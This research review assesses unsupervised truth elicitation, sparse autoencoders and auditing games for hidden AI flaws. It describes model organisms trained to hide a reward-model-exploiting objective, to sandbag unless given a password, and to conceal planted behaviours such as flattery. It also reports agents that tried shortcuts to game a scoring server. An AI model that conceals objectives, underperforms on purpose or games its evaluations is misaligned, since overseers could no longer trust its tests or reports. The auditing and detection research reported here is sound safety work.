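| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better assistant response (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

The reference labels are the true ones, except for Alpaca, where they come from one human annotator per example. The CCS figures use the best layer and the better of the two signs, both chosen with test labels. This gives CCS, the older method, an advantage, but ICM still scored at least 10 points higher.

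Wen, Ankner and colleagues were suspicious because their results were so close to those from training on real labels. They ran the algorithm on a file without labels, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code. But *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that true labels had entered through the rule about contradictions. For TruthfulQA, the rule required two answers to the same question to have the same label if their true labels matched and different labels if they did not. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government. The answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all false, so the rule requires them to share a label, and a model that recognises London as a capital can reject all four.

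This leak probably explains only a small part of the TruthfulQA score, since removing the rule made the results only moderately worse. The rules for the other tasks did not use true labels.

Shrivastava and colleagues then asked how much of ICM was needed. Prompts containing a few examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. Such examples can show the model what the task looks like, though not which answers are right. They did better with a simple method that fed the model's own predictions back as examples and removed contradictions. It recovered 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91% to 99% with fine-tuning. Nearly matching true labels on these datasets is therefore weak evidence for any particular method.

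The ceiling was also low because the training sets had only about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on true labels gained around 10 percentage points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. An oracle's result depends on how much labelled data it has, so a small gap may only mean that it had little.

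They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. They declined to report the peak because a user without labels would not know when to stop.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that these methods get their right answers from pretraining, so the whole process is semi-supervised even though the search for coherent labels is unsupervised. Pretraining does not supply every answer, however. Wen, Ankner and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favored mentioning the sun.

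### Three conditions missing from standard tests

These studies used unusually convenient datasets, in which true and false answers were about equally common, no other feature was more prominent than truth, and every question had an answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removed these conditions one at a time.

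The experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The prompting methods used no examples, examples with random labels, or examples the model had labelled itself. The probes included CCS and PCA, which takes the direction in which the paired activations differ most. Another probe was trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers was larger, in the hope of generalising from these easy cases to hard ones. The ceilings were prompts with correctly labelled examples and probes trained on the true labels for the task.

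For the test of prominent features, the researchers had the model choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. They added a sentence saying that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution changed most scores by less than 5 points, and altering its tense changed most by less than 2.

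In other tests, methods gave answers that fit a different question from the one in the prompt. One prompt asked whether political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were accurate. For every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method except ensembles of PCA probes, the answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Another prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit. For all of these methods except prompting with the model's own labels, the answers matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their sexual explicitness, or better.

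To test unbalanced data, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one. With balanced data, CCS could reach 0.75 on the smaller model.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog version of the work, attributes low scores on balanced data partly to prominent features such as length. Even the score of 0.87 may partly reflect who wrote the commands, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones.

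Imbalance had a less predictable effect on the maths problems. CCS and PCA did significantly worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well as usual or better when every one was incorrect. The second result is surprising. If every solution is incorrect, the version that calls a solution true is always false, so subtracting the averages should remove the difference in truth along with the difference in wording.

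For questions without an answer, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, for example on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low scores and the opinions scores in between. They measured this as:

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores ÷ variance of an equal mixture of all scores

The result is 0.5 if both kinds of statement have the same distribution of scores, and approaches 1 if the opinions cluster in the middle. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. A probe trained on true labels, with a target of 0.5 for the opinions, did well, so the activations contained the necessary information. CCS learned to separate maths from politics, while prompting with the model's own labels treated all the liberal opinions as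 correct. The researchers acknowledge that this mixture of maths and politics is unrealistic.

The "two hopes" in the title are to combine unsupervised training with labelled easy examples, and to combine many probes. Both methods sometimes helped, but neither did so reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM, fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods.

Their own tests also used labels to help the probes. They chose the layer where CCS performed best on the original GSM8K problems, and gave each unsupervised probe the sign with the higher AUROC. GSM8K is public, so a user checking computer commands could choose a layer in the same way. For the modified maths problems, however, the labels used to choose the layer came from the same dataset. A user without labels for the task could not choose the sign by AUROC, so the realistic scores may still be too high.

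This kind of failure would be hard to notice in use. A CCS probe that tracks political leaning can be just as consistent and confident as one that tracks truth, so its training loss would not reveal the problem. Nor would a standard benchmark that lacks the misleading feature. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Without known cases to test it on, users might discover that it did not work only after a disaster. They could add a professor's opinion to some questions and count how many answers changed, but, as with the hospital tags on X-rays, they would first have to think of the feature.

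### Agents that optimise the recovered gap

Because the performance gap recovered is a single number, AI agents can try to maximise it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this task to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with four billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods to predict which chat responses people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

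The agents could not see the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a score calculated from those labels. This is oracle selection without Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's limit of 20 evaluations. The agents also looked for shortcuts. One ignored the teacher on maths problems after noticing that the most common answer was usually right, and one ran the code on coding problems to see whether it worked. The researchers disqualified such entries. They found that limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours.

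Some of the agents' methods avoided the problems of earlier work. One, which scored 0.93, used CCS but chose the layer using the training loss and the sign using agreement with the weak teacher's labels. A user could do both if the teacher is right more often than not.

The methods transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where it roughly doubled the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. The researchers kept the methods fixed for these tests but allowed changes to their settings, so the scores may partly reflect further tuning on labels.

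They also tested a method in Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4, after it had scored 0.78 on the original task. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect they did not draw out the model's preferences well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

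In a later project, Anthropic had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, as measured by public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is better evidence of transfer, but people already knew how to measure these failures. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

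## Sparse autoencoders tested on concepts known in advance

The methods in the previous section look for one property, truth, without labels. A sparse autoencoder looks for thousands of properties at once, also without labels. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features, taken from a long list that it learns during training:

activation ≈ constant + Σ (strength of feature i × direction of feature i)

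Training a sparse autoencoder minimises the difference between a model's activations and the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, while keeping most feature strengths at zero. Researchers or a language model then read the texts on which a feature is strongest and write a description of it, such as "Arabic text".

Sparse autoencoders are appealing because a feature might represent something nobody had thought to look for. But nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model, so researchers cannot directly check what an autoencoder has missed. Instead, they usually test whether it has a feature for a concept they can already label. They often use the same labels to choose which of the thousands of features to use.

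### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on a small language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender, and no label in the data could separate gender from profession.

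In their method, SHIFT, a person removes the unwanted features. They first identified the 67 features that they estimated most affected the classifier's accuracy. After reading texts that activated each one, they judged 55 irrelevant to profession. One, for example, promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero and, as an optional last step, trained the classifier further on the same biased data.

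They tested the result on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They used labels from balanced data to build three reference classifiers. They made the first by removing the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, and the second by removing the 55 individual neurons that contributed most. They trained the third, which they called the oracle, on balanced data from the start.

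| Classifier | Uses balanced labels | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | No | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | No | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Neurons chosen with labels | Yes | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Features chosen with labels | Yes | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Oracle | Yes | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

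Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. SHIFT achieved 76% of the oracle's improvement over the original classifier in worst-group accuracy, or 96% with retraining.

Removing neurons helped much less than removing features, even when labels were used to choose the neurons, so the autoencoder contributed something. The person's choice of features matched the label-based choice on profession accuracy and beat it by 13 points on worst-group accuracy, so the label-based version is not an upper limit. It removed features according to their effect on gender predictions, whereas a person could also consider whether a feature was useful for recognising a profession. It also removed 55 features because the person had chosen that many.

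Marks and colleagues describe SHIFT as usable without knowing the unwanted signal in advance, but their own test still relied on one piece of privileged information. They judged the features themselves, knowing that the signal was gender, and did not test the method with anyone who hadn't been told.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task may also have been too easy. The post used a different language model and simply deleted gender-related words from the biased training data. The resulting classifier scored 92.7% on unbiased data, compared with 89% for the post's own oracle. The oracle's lower score, from a single random seed, again shows that a classifier trained on better labels does not always set the upper limit on performance.

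Inspecting features might reveal that gender is the problem, which someone deleting words must already know. In an online discussion, Marks put little weight on this advantage. He was unsure that interpretability helps to discover spurious correlations, and was more impressed that SHIFT could remove a known correlation without labelled examples of it. He said the success of word deletion made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks.

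### Dictionaries built from labels

A sparse autoencoder can fail because its training went wrong or because no short list of features could describe the activations. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) separated these explanations by building a dictionary of labeled features. They used a well-studied task in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They created a feature for each possible value of three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and the order of the names.

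These supervised dictionaries approximated the activations well with as few as three active features, and replacing one feature with another changed one attribute precisely. This shows that a good sparse description exists for this task, so an autoencoder's failure to find one cannot be attributed to the model. The comparison still depends on the three attributes the researchers chose, and an autoencoder could score badly because it divided the same activations in another reasonable way.

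### Probing and steering against supervised baselines

In 2025, several teams asked whether autoencoders improve on simple methods when everyone has labels. The broadest test of detection was by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy, and trained probes on Gemma 2 9B. To build an autoencoder probe, they first ranked the features with the training labels:

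score of feature i = | average strength on positive examples − average strength on negative examples |

They then fitted a logistic regression to the top 16 or 128 features. The labels are not privileged here, because the intended user has them and the competing probes use them too. But the test measures whether the features help someone who can already label the concept, not whether the concept can be found without labels.

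Kantamneni and colleagues compared two toolkits, one with five ordinary kinds of probe and one that added autoencoder probes. For each task, they picked the best probe in each toolkit on validation data and compared the two on test data, so the larger toolkit couldn't win just by having more chances at a lucky test score. They were less strict elsewhere. They chose the autoencoders' settings by average test score, which favoured the autoencoders, and used the layer where the ordinary probes did best, which favoured the ordinary probes.

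With plenty of balanced data, adding autoencoder probes to the toolkit slightly lowered average performance, and they were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks. They did not meaningfully improve average performance when training data were scarce or unbalanced, or when some labels were wrong, and they often generalised worse. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

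The apparent advantage of autoencoder probes depended on the baseline. When these probes could use every token in the text instead of only the last, they beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% after Kantamneni and colleagues built an ordinary probe that could also use every token. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports this pattern throughout the project, with early gains disappearing once the team found a strong baseline.

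Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied harmful intent in user prompts, a concept with a clear use in safety. They trained on 4,046 examples that included four jailbreaks, then tested on 3,850 examples from other datasets with two new jailbreaks. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for instance by asking the model to repeat a dangerous-sounding prompt in capitals.

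Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new distribution. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fit it and did well on similar test data, but was distinctly worse on the new distribution. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did significantly worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. Partly because of these results, the team reduced its work on improving autoencoders.

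Marks argued that even an autoencoder that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce probes that generalise better, because the experiment also assumes that classifiers do better when they depend on only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but a large gap implied that the autoencoder lacked the right concepts. Either harmful intent is not a basic concept for the model or the autoencoder failed to learn it. We cannot determine which from the probing result, but we might be able to with a dictionary built with labels, like the one by Makelov, Lange and Nanda.

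*AxBench* (2025) tested concept detection and steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its output includes a chosen concept. According to *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark has 500 concepts and synthetic texts with and without each one. For steering, the researchers found the autoencoder feature that best predicted the concept in labelled texts and increased that feature's strength. A language model then judged whether the response was fluent, answered the user and included the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning beat the autoencoder at steering, and four baselines, including prompting and logistic regression, beat it at detection.

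The texts may have made detection easier than in ordinary use. One of the generation prompts told the writing model to include the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", so a reader might notice the concept just because it was out of place.

The choice of feature also affected the result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning baseline by using a different supervised procedure to select and describe features. As with the causal estimators in the first section, useful options seem to have already existed but were hard to recognise. The improvement is legitimate because a user who wants to steer towards a known concept can produce labelled texts for it, but it does not help someone who does not know which concept matters.

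### Planted features and random directions

Researchers can find out what an autoencoder misses if they generate the activations themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) planted 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space. Some features are common and others rare, and some can be active only when a more general one is, such as "golden retriever" and "dog". The standard test trains autoencoders with 4,096 features, because real models probably contain more concepts than any autoencoder has features.

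To score an autoencoder, the benchmark matches each learned feature with the planted feature closest to it in direction. It then calculates F1, which combines the share of a feature's activations that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. The best architecture reached an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes trained on the true labels of the 4,096 most common planted features. The 0.88 is an average over learned features, so it leaves out planted features that no learned feature matches, and at least three quarters of the planted features must be unmatched.

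Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a best case because every planted concept is a direction in activation space, which matches the assumption behind sparse autoencoders. An architecture that fails on the benchmark is therefore unlikely to work on a real model. Success is weaker evidence, since a real model may contain structures that nobody thought to simulate.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gave the autoencoders even more help. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and set the autoencoders to match both numbers, which nobody knows for a real language model. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four architectures recovered only 7–9% of the planted features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still explained 71% of the variation in the activations, so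 good reconstruction did not mean an autoencoder had found the right features.

Readers can easily overlook privileged settings like this in a results table. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also sets the number of learned features to the true number, 16,384, in one experiment on SynthSAEBench, though it uses 4,096 in another.

On real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions whose learning they had restricted. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. When they probed for a labeled concept using the single best feature, these random directions reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as the trained autoencoder. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Anthropic's best random direction for detecting sleeper agents benefited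 from a similar selection.

Other results came closest to those of full training when the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Language models then predicted when a feature would be active, based on its description, with 0.88 accuracy, compared with 0.90 for full training. In a test of editing one fact without disturbing others, this version matched or beat the trained autoencoder, while fully random directions scored 0.57–0.62 against roughly 0.72–0.74.

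The looser restriction is a weak test of randomness. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is a lot of learning, since two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions usually have a cosine near zero. The probing result with fully fixed directions is stronger evidence that a high score does not require learned features.

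*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used planted features to check the metrics. It built a perfect autoencoder from the true directions and activations of the first 4,096 features in SynthSAEBench. One metric in SAEBench, the standard test suite, automates SHIFT by using labels to choose which features to remove from a biased classifier. On this metric, 11 of 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one. When 500 features were removed, the metric's correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse.

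Probing tracked true quality more closely, but it barely distinguished good autoencoders from mediocre ones. Probes using 16 features detected single planted features with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained autoencoder, even though the average match between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Concepts nobody specified

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results concern the wrong kind of task. In probing and steering, the researcher supplies the concept. They say autoencoders are better suited to questions whose answer is a concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have said in advance that it was the answer, even if it is familiar once someone points it out.

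There is good reason to expect a difference, because a feature that misses half the cases of a concept is a poor detector but may still suggest the right hypothesis. The researcher can then label the texts for that concept directly and check whether the concept predicts clicks, without using the feature again.

The best support comes from an experiment by Movva and others that Peng and colleagues summarise. The researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of texts, selected features that predicted an outcome such as clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or skipping the autoencoder, and human raters found them more helpful. The method uses outcome labels, which anyone studying clicks already has, but the researchers did not give it the concepts. However, finding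 patterns in text is a different problem from finding what a model conceals.

Peng and colleagues also cite work on a model writing a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line ending in that word. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported that interpretation. The case shows that features can reveal something unexpected, but it does not compare them with other ways of finding it.

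Direct comparisons of how well autoencoders and other methods find unexpected dataset flaws are harder to interpret. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They then showed that an ordinary probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, was also most active on punctuation, but by then they knew what to look for. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also used autoencoder features to find formatting differences in their data, and thought they could plausibly have found them by other means with more time. Neither team tested whether people without autoencoders would notice the same flaws in the same data.

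Sparse autoencoders may miss rare concepts. When Korznikov and colleagues tested them on synthetic data with features of varying frequency, the autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. An unexpected flaw that a safety team is looking for may be seldom active. Korznikov and colleagues did not try their random versions of the autoencoders on hypothesis generation, so it is also unclear how much of the success at that task depends on what the autoencoder learned.

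Marks sees more value in cases where people can name a concept but have no data that isolates it. One possible example is distinguishing a model that reports its own beliefs from one that reports its user's, since the two may give the same answers throughout training. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise often, because a team willing to invest in interpretability could put the same effort into collecting better data. SHIFT was tested on a case of this kind, but word deletion performed equally well. A test of discovery would have to hide the flaw from the people using each tool, as some auditing games do.

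## Auditing games: what the auditors are given

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors, who may be people or AI agents, try to find it. The organisers don't tell the auditors what the flaw is, which is the most obvious kind of privileged information, but they still decide what the auditors can inspect, what the auditors know about the model beforehand and whether there is anything to find.

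### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Reward models score a chatbot's responses during training, in place of human raters.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on an open-weight model. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases, such as a supposed preference for film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places and chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases in conversation, and finally to resist questions about its aim. The model also exploited biases left out of the second stage, which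 suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

Four teams investigated the original model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three of them had the model's weights and samples of its training data. Those three found the objective, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Because only one team had such limited access, we cannot separate the effect of access from differences in skill or luck.

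Access to the training data was unusually valuable in this game because the data contained documents describing the flaw. A team that noticed a stray film recommendation could search the data and find a document explaining where the habit came from. Developers can search their own training data too, but data that accidentally causes a flaw rarely includes an explanation of it.

The interpretability tools had a similar advantage because, according to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, the sparse autoencoders in the original game were trained on the documents about the biases. For their replication, they used a standard autoencoder that had not been trained on those documents. One of the 20 features most active across the prompts they had used to train the behaviour was active where the model exploited a bias, but they already knew which passages to check. In the model they had started from,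 the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual description would not have pointed to reward models. They were unsure whether finding it would have helped an auditing team.

Black-box methods sometimes worked on the original model. When Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had it write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4% when it continued a text about "the assistant" in the third person. Both methods bypass the usual chat format, so an auditor with only a chat window might not be able to use them. Neither worked on the replication once it had learned to conceal its aim.

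Every team also knew two things that a real auditor would not. They knew that something was hidden in the model, so they had reason to keep looking when early tests found nothing. They also knew to look for one objective, which could explain many odd habits at once. A real model may have several unrelated flaws, or none.

### Agents that repeat the game

Human auditors can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In 2025, Anthropic therefore gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop. This raised the success rate to 42%.

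That increase is small for the number of runs. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of only four runs would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). With many more runs than that, part of the difficulty must be recognising the right answer among the wrong ones, unless the runs tend to fail together.

The conditions were realistic for a developer, but not for an outside auditor. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and training data search were key to winning, and an outsider may have neither. The researchers also used this game to develop the agent. They took precautions against overfitting, but acknowledge that the results may not be representative.

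Two other agents show how the task changes when the auditor knows what to look for. One received a description of a behaviour that somebody else had already thought of, and only had to build a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other agent had no description and surfaced seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to review the large number of suspicious transcripts it produced. The three agents worked on different tasks, so the difference between 88% and 13% does not measure the value of the description.

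### A game about hidden abilities

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could make a dangerous model look harmless in a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), at the UK's AI Security Institute and two partner organisations, studied this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password known only to the red team. The password was therefore privileged information, like a backdoor's trigger.

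One sandbagger, Cedar, underperformed on many tests. The red team had trained it to imitate the outputs of a much smaller model, so its mistakes looked genuine. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. To provoke false alarms, the red team also gave Oak and two of the three benign models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages partway through their reasoning.

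In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could examine the models' activations but not train the models. They relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and they classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three benign models and concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five fit to deploy. A deception probe similar to Apollo's had given Cedar high scores on many tests, but the auditors did not trust the probe enough to act on this, partly because it also responded to harmless double negatives in other models.

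In the second phase, the auditors could train the models. They fine-tuned a model on one question from a test, with a correct worked answer from a stronger model, and measured how much its accuracy on the whole test improved. Cedar improved so much that the auditors raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking exercises. A later check showed that training on one demonstration would have raised Oak's accuracy there by about 35 percentage points, which Taylor and colleagues believe would have been enough to reveal that it was sandbagging. The auditors got two of their five classifications right.

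The demonstration is not privileged information if the auditors can solve the task themselves or have another model that can. They need a correct answer, but they don't need the password or any sign that the model is sandbagging. But for open-ended research tasks, there may be no one who can supply a correct answer.

Training on a single demonstration was also better at restoring hidden abilities than at proving that a model had hidden them. One benign model gained 10 points on a science test after the same training, and so did the auditors' trusted reference model on a reasoning test. The auditors kept the training stage with the highest accuracy, which tends to exaggerate the gain for every model, whether or not it was hiding abilities.

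After the game, the researchers tried other methods, including sparse autoencoders and adding noise to the weights. Some gave promising results, but by then everyone knew which models were sandbagging, so Taylor and colleagues did not treat these results as strong evidence that the auditors could have won.

### AuditBench

These games involved only a handful of models, which is too few to compare many tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, all playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

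The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They fine-tuned some models, called transcript-trained, on chats in which the assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with ordinary chats. They fine-tuned the others, called document-trained, on 40,000 invented documents reporting that PRISM-4 behaved this way. Many of the models then confessed when questioned. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report that document-trained models did so on about half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore trained the models to conceal their behaviour, using either a weaker method that showed them examples of good concealment or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. The stronger method reduced confessions to about 2% or less. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

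The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and is instructed to identify the planted behaviour. After generating 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if another language model judges that any of them matches the true behaviour. In each of the 13 settings, the agent has chat access, either alone or with one extra tool. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model in each setting.

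Three of the black-box tools bypass the normal chat format. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words, user sampling has it write the user's message, and text completion has it continue plain text. In the "scaffolded" version of each tool, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the agent sees all the results. The table gives average success rates over all 56 models:

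| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Scaffolded text completion, the best tool, led because of its results on document-trained models. It succeeded on 86.6% of audits when these models had the weaker concealment training and 82.6% when they had the stronger. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on transcript-trained models. The researchers note that the tool suits the way document-trained models learned their behaviour, since a model trained on thousands of reports about PRISM-4 can easily continue another one. Microsoft's backdoor scanner similarly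 works best when a model has memorised its poisoned examples, so an auditor needs to know how a flaw arose to choose a tool that suits it.

How the researchers trained a model also made a large difference with other tools. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on document-trained models with weaker concealment training but 22.2% on transcript-trained models with stronger concealment training. On this hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

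*How to train your model organism* (2026) provides further evidence that auditing success depends on how experimenters build the target model. In audits of medical models with planted biases, black-box success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the bias appeared in a model's written reasoning, so black-box auditing will look effective if experimenters build models whose flaws appear in their reasoning.

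#### What the white-box tools added

The five white-box settings gave the agent sparse autoencoder features, an activation oracle, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into words. On document-trained models with weaker concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript-trained models with the same concealment training, they changed it by less than one percentage point. With stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on transcript-trained models.

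Steering towards honesty distorts these averages. It often made models admit to misalignment they did not have, and it lowered the agent's success by 13 points across the benchmark. On the easiest group, it scored 11 points below ordinary chat, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 11 points above ordinary chat. If honesty steering did as badly on models with stronger concealment training as it did overall, the other four lowered success there by only about one point. These four were therefore quite useful on easy targets and nearly useless, but probably not very harmful, on hard ones.

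Even the gains on easy targets may be overstated, because the researchers used 12 of the 56 models to tune the tools' settings, such as steering strength and the threshold for filtering autoencoder features. These 12 models covered six behaviours and had all received the weaker concealment training, so they included six of the 14 models in the easiest group. Tuning on models with known flaws is reasonable, since any auditor could build some, but those models should not then count towards the test score.

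The benchmark's main success for sparse autoencoders involves one of the six behaviours, a model's scepticism of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and eight of 16 with autoencoder features, some of which concerned regulation and AI governance. This model was in the set used for tuning. Activation oracles did better, with 14 successes, and two of the scaffolded black-box tools had 15 each. Across the benchmark, autoencoders provided little benefit on any kind of target. The benchmark used standard autoencoders for the base model, unlike the original hidden-objective game.

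### Why good evidence may not help the agent

Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but did not help the agent. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In one of these tests, a language model was given a description of the hidden behaviour and judged whether a tool's output was strong evidence of it. A tool passed on an audited model if at least 10% of its outputs counted as strong evidence.

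This is an oracle result because the judge knew the answer and only had to recognise a connection to it, while the agent had to think of the answer itself. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. An autoencoder feature for the input and output formats of programming problems looks like an excellent clue to anyone who knows this, but the agent didn't know it. When it saw such features, it asked the model general questions about puzzles and code.

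The researchers also ran a test without this advantage, in which a language model read the tool's output and made ten guesses at the behaviour. Comparing this test with the full audits is fairer, because neither reveals the behaviour. The test still leaves out the agent's decisions about when to use the tool and what to do next.

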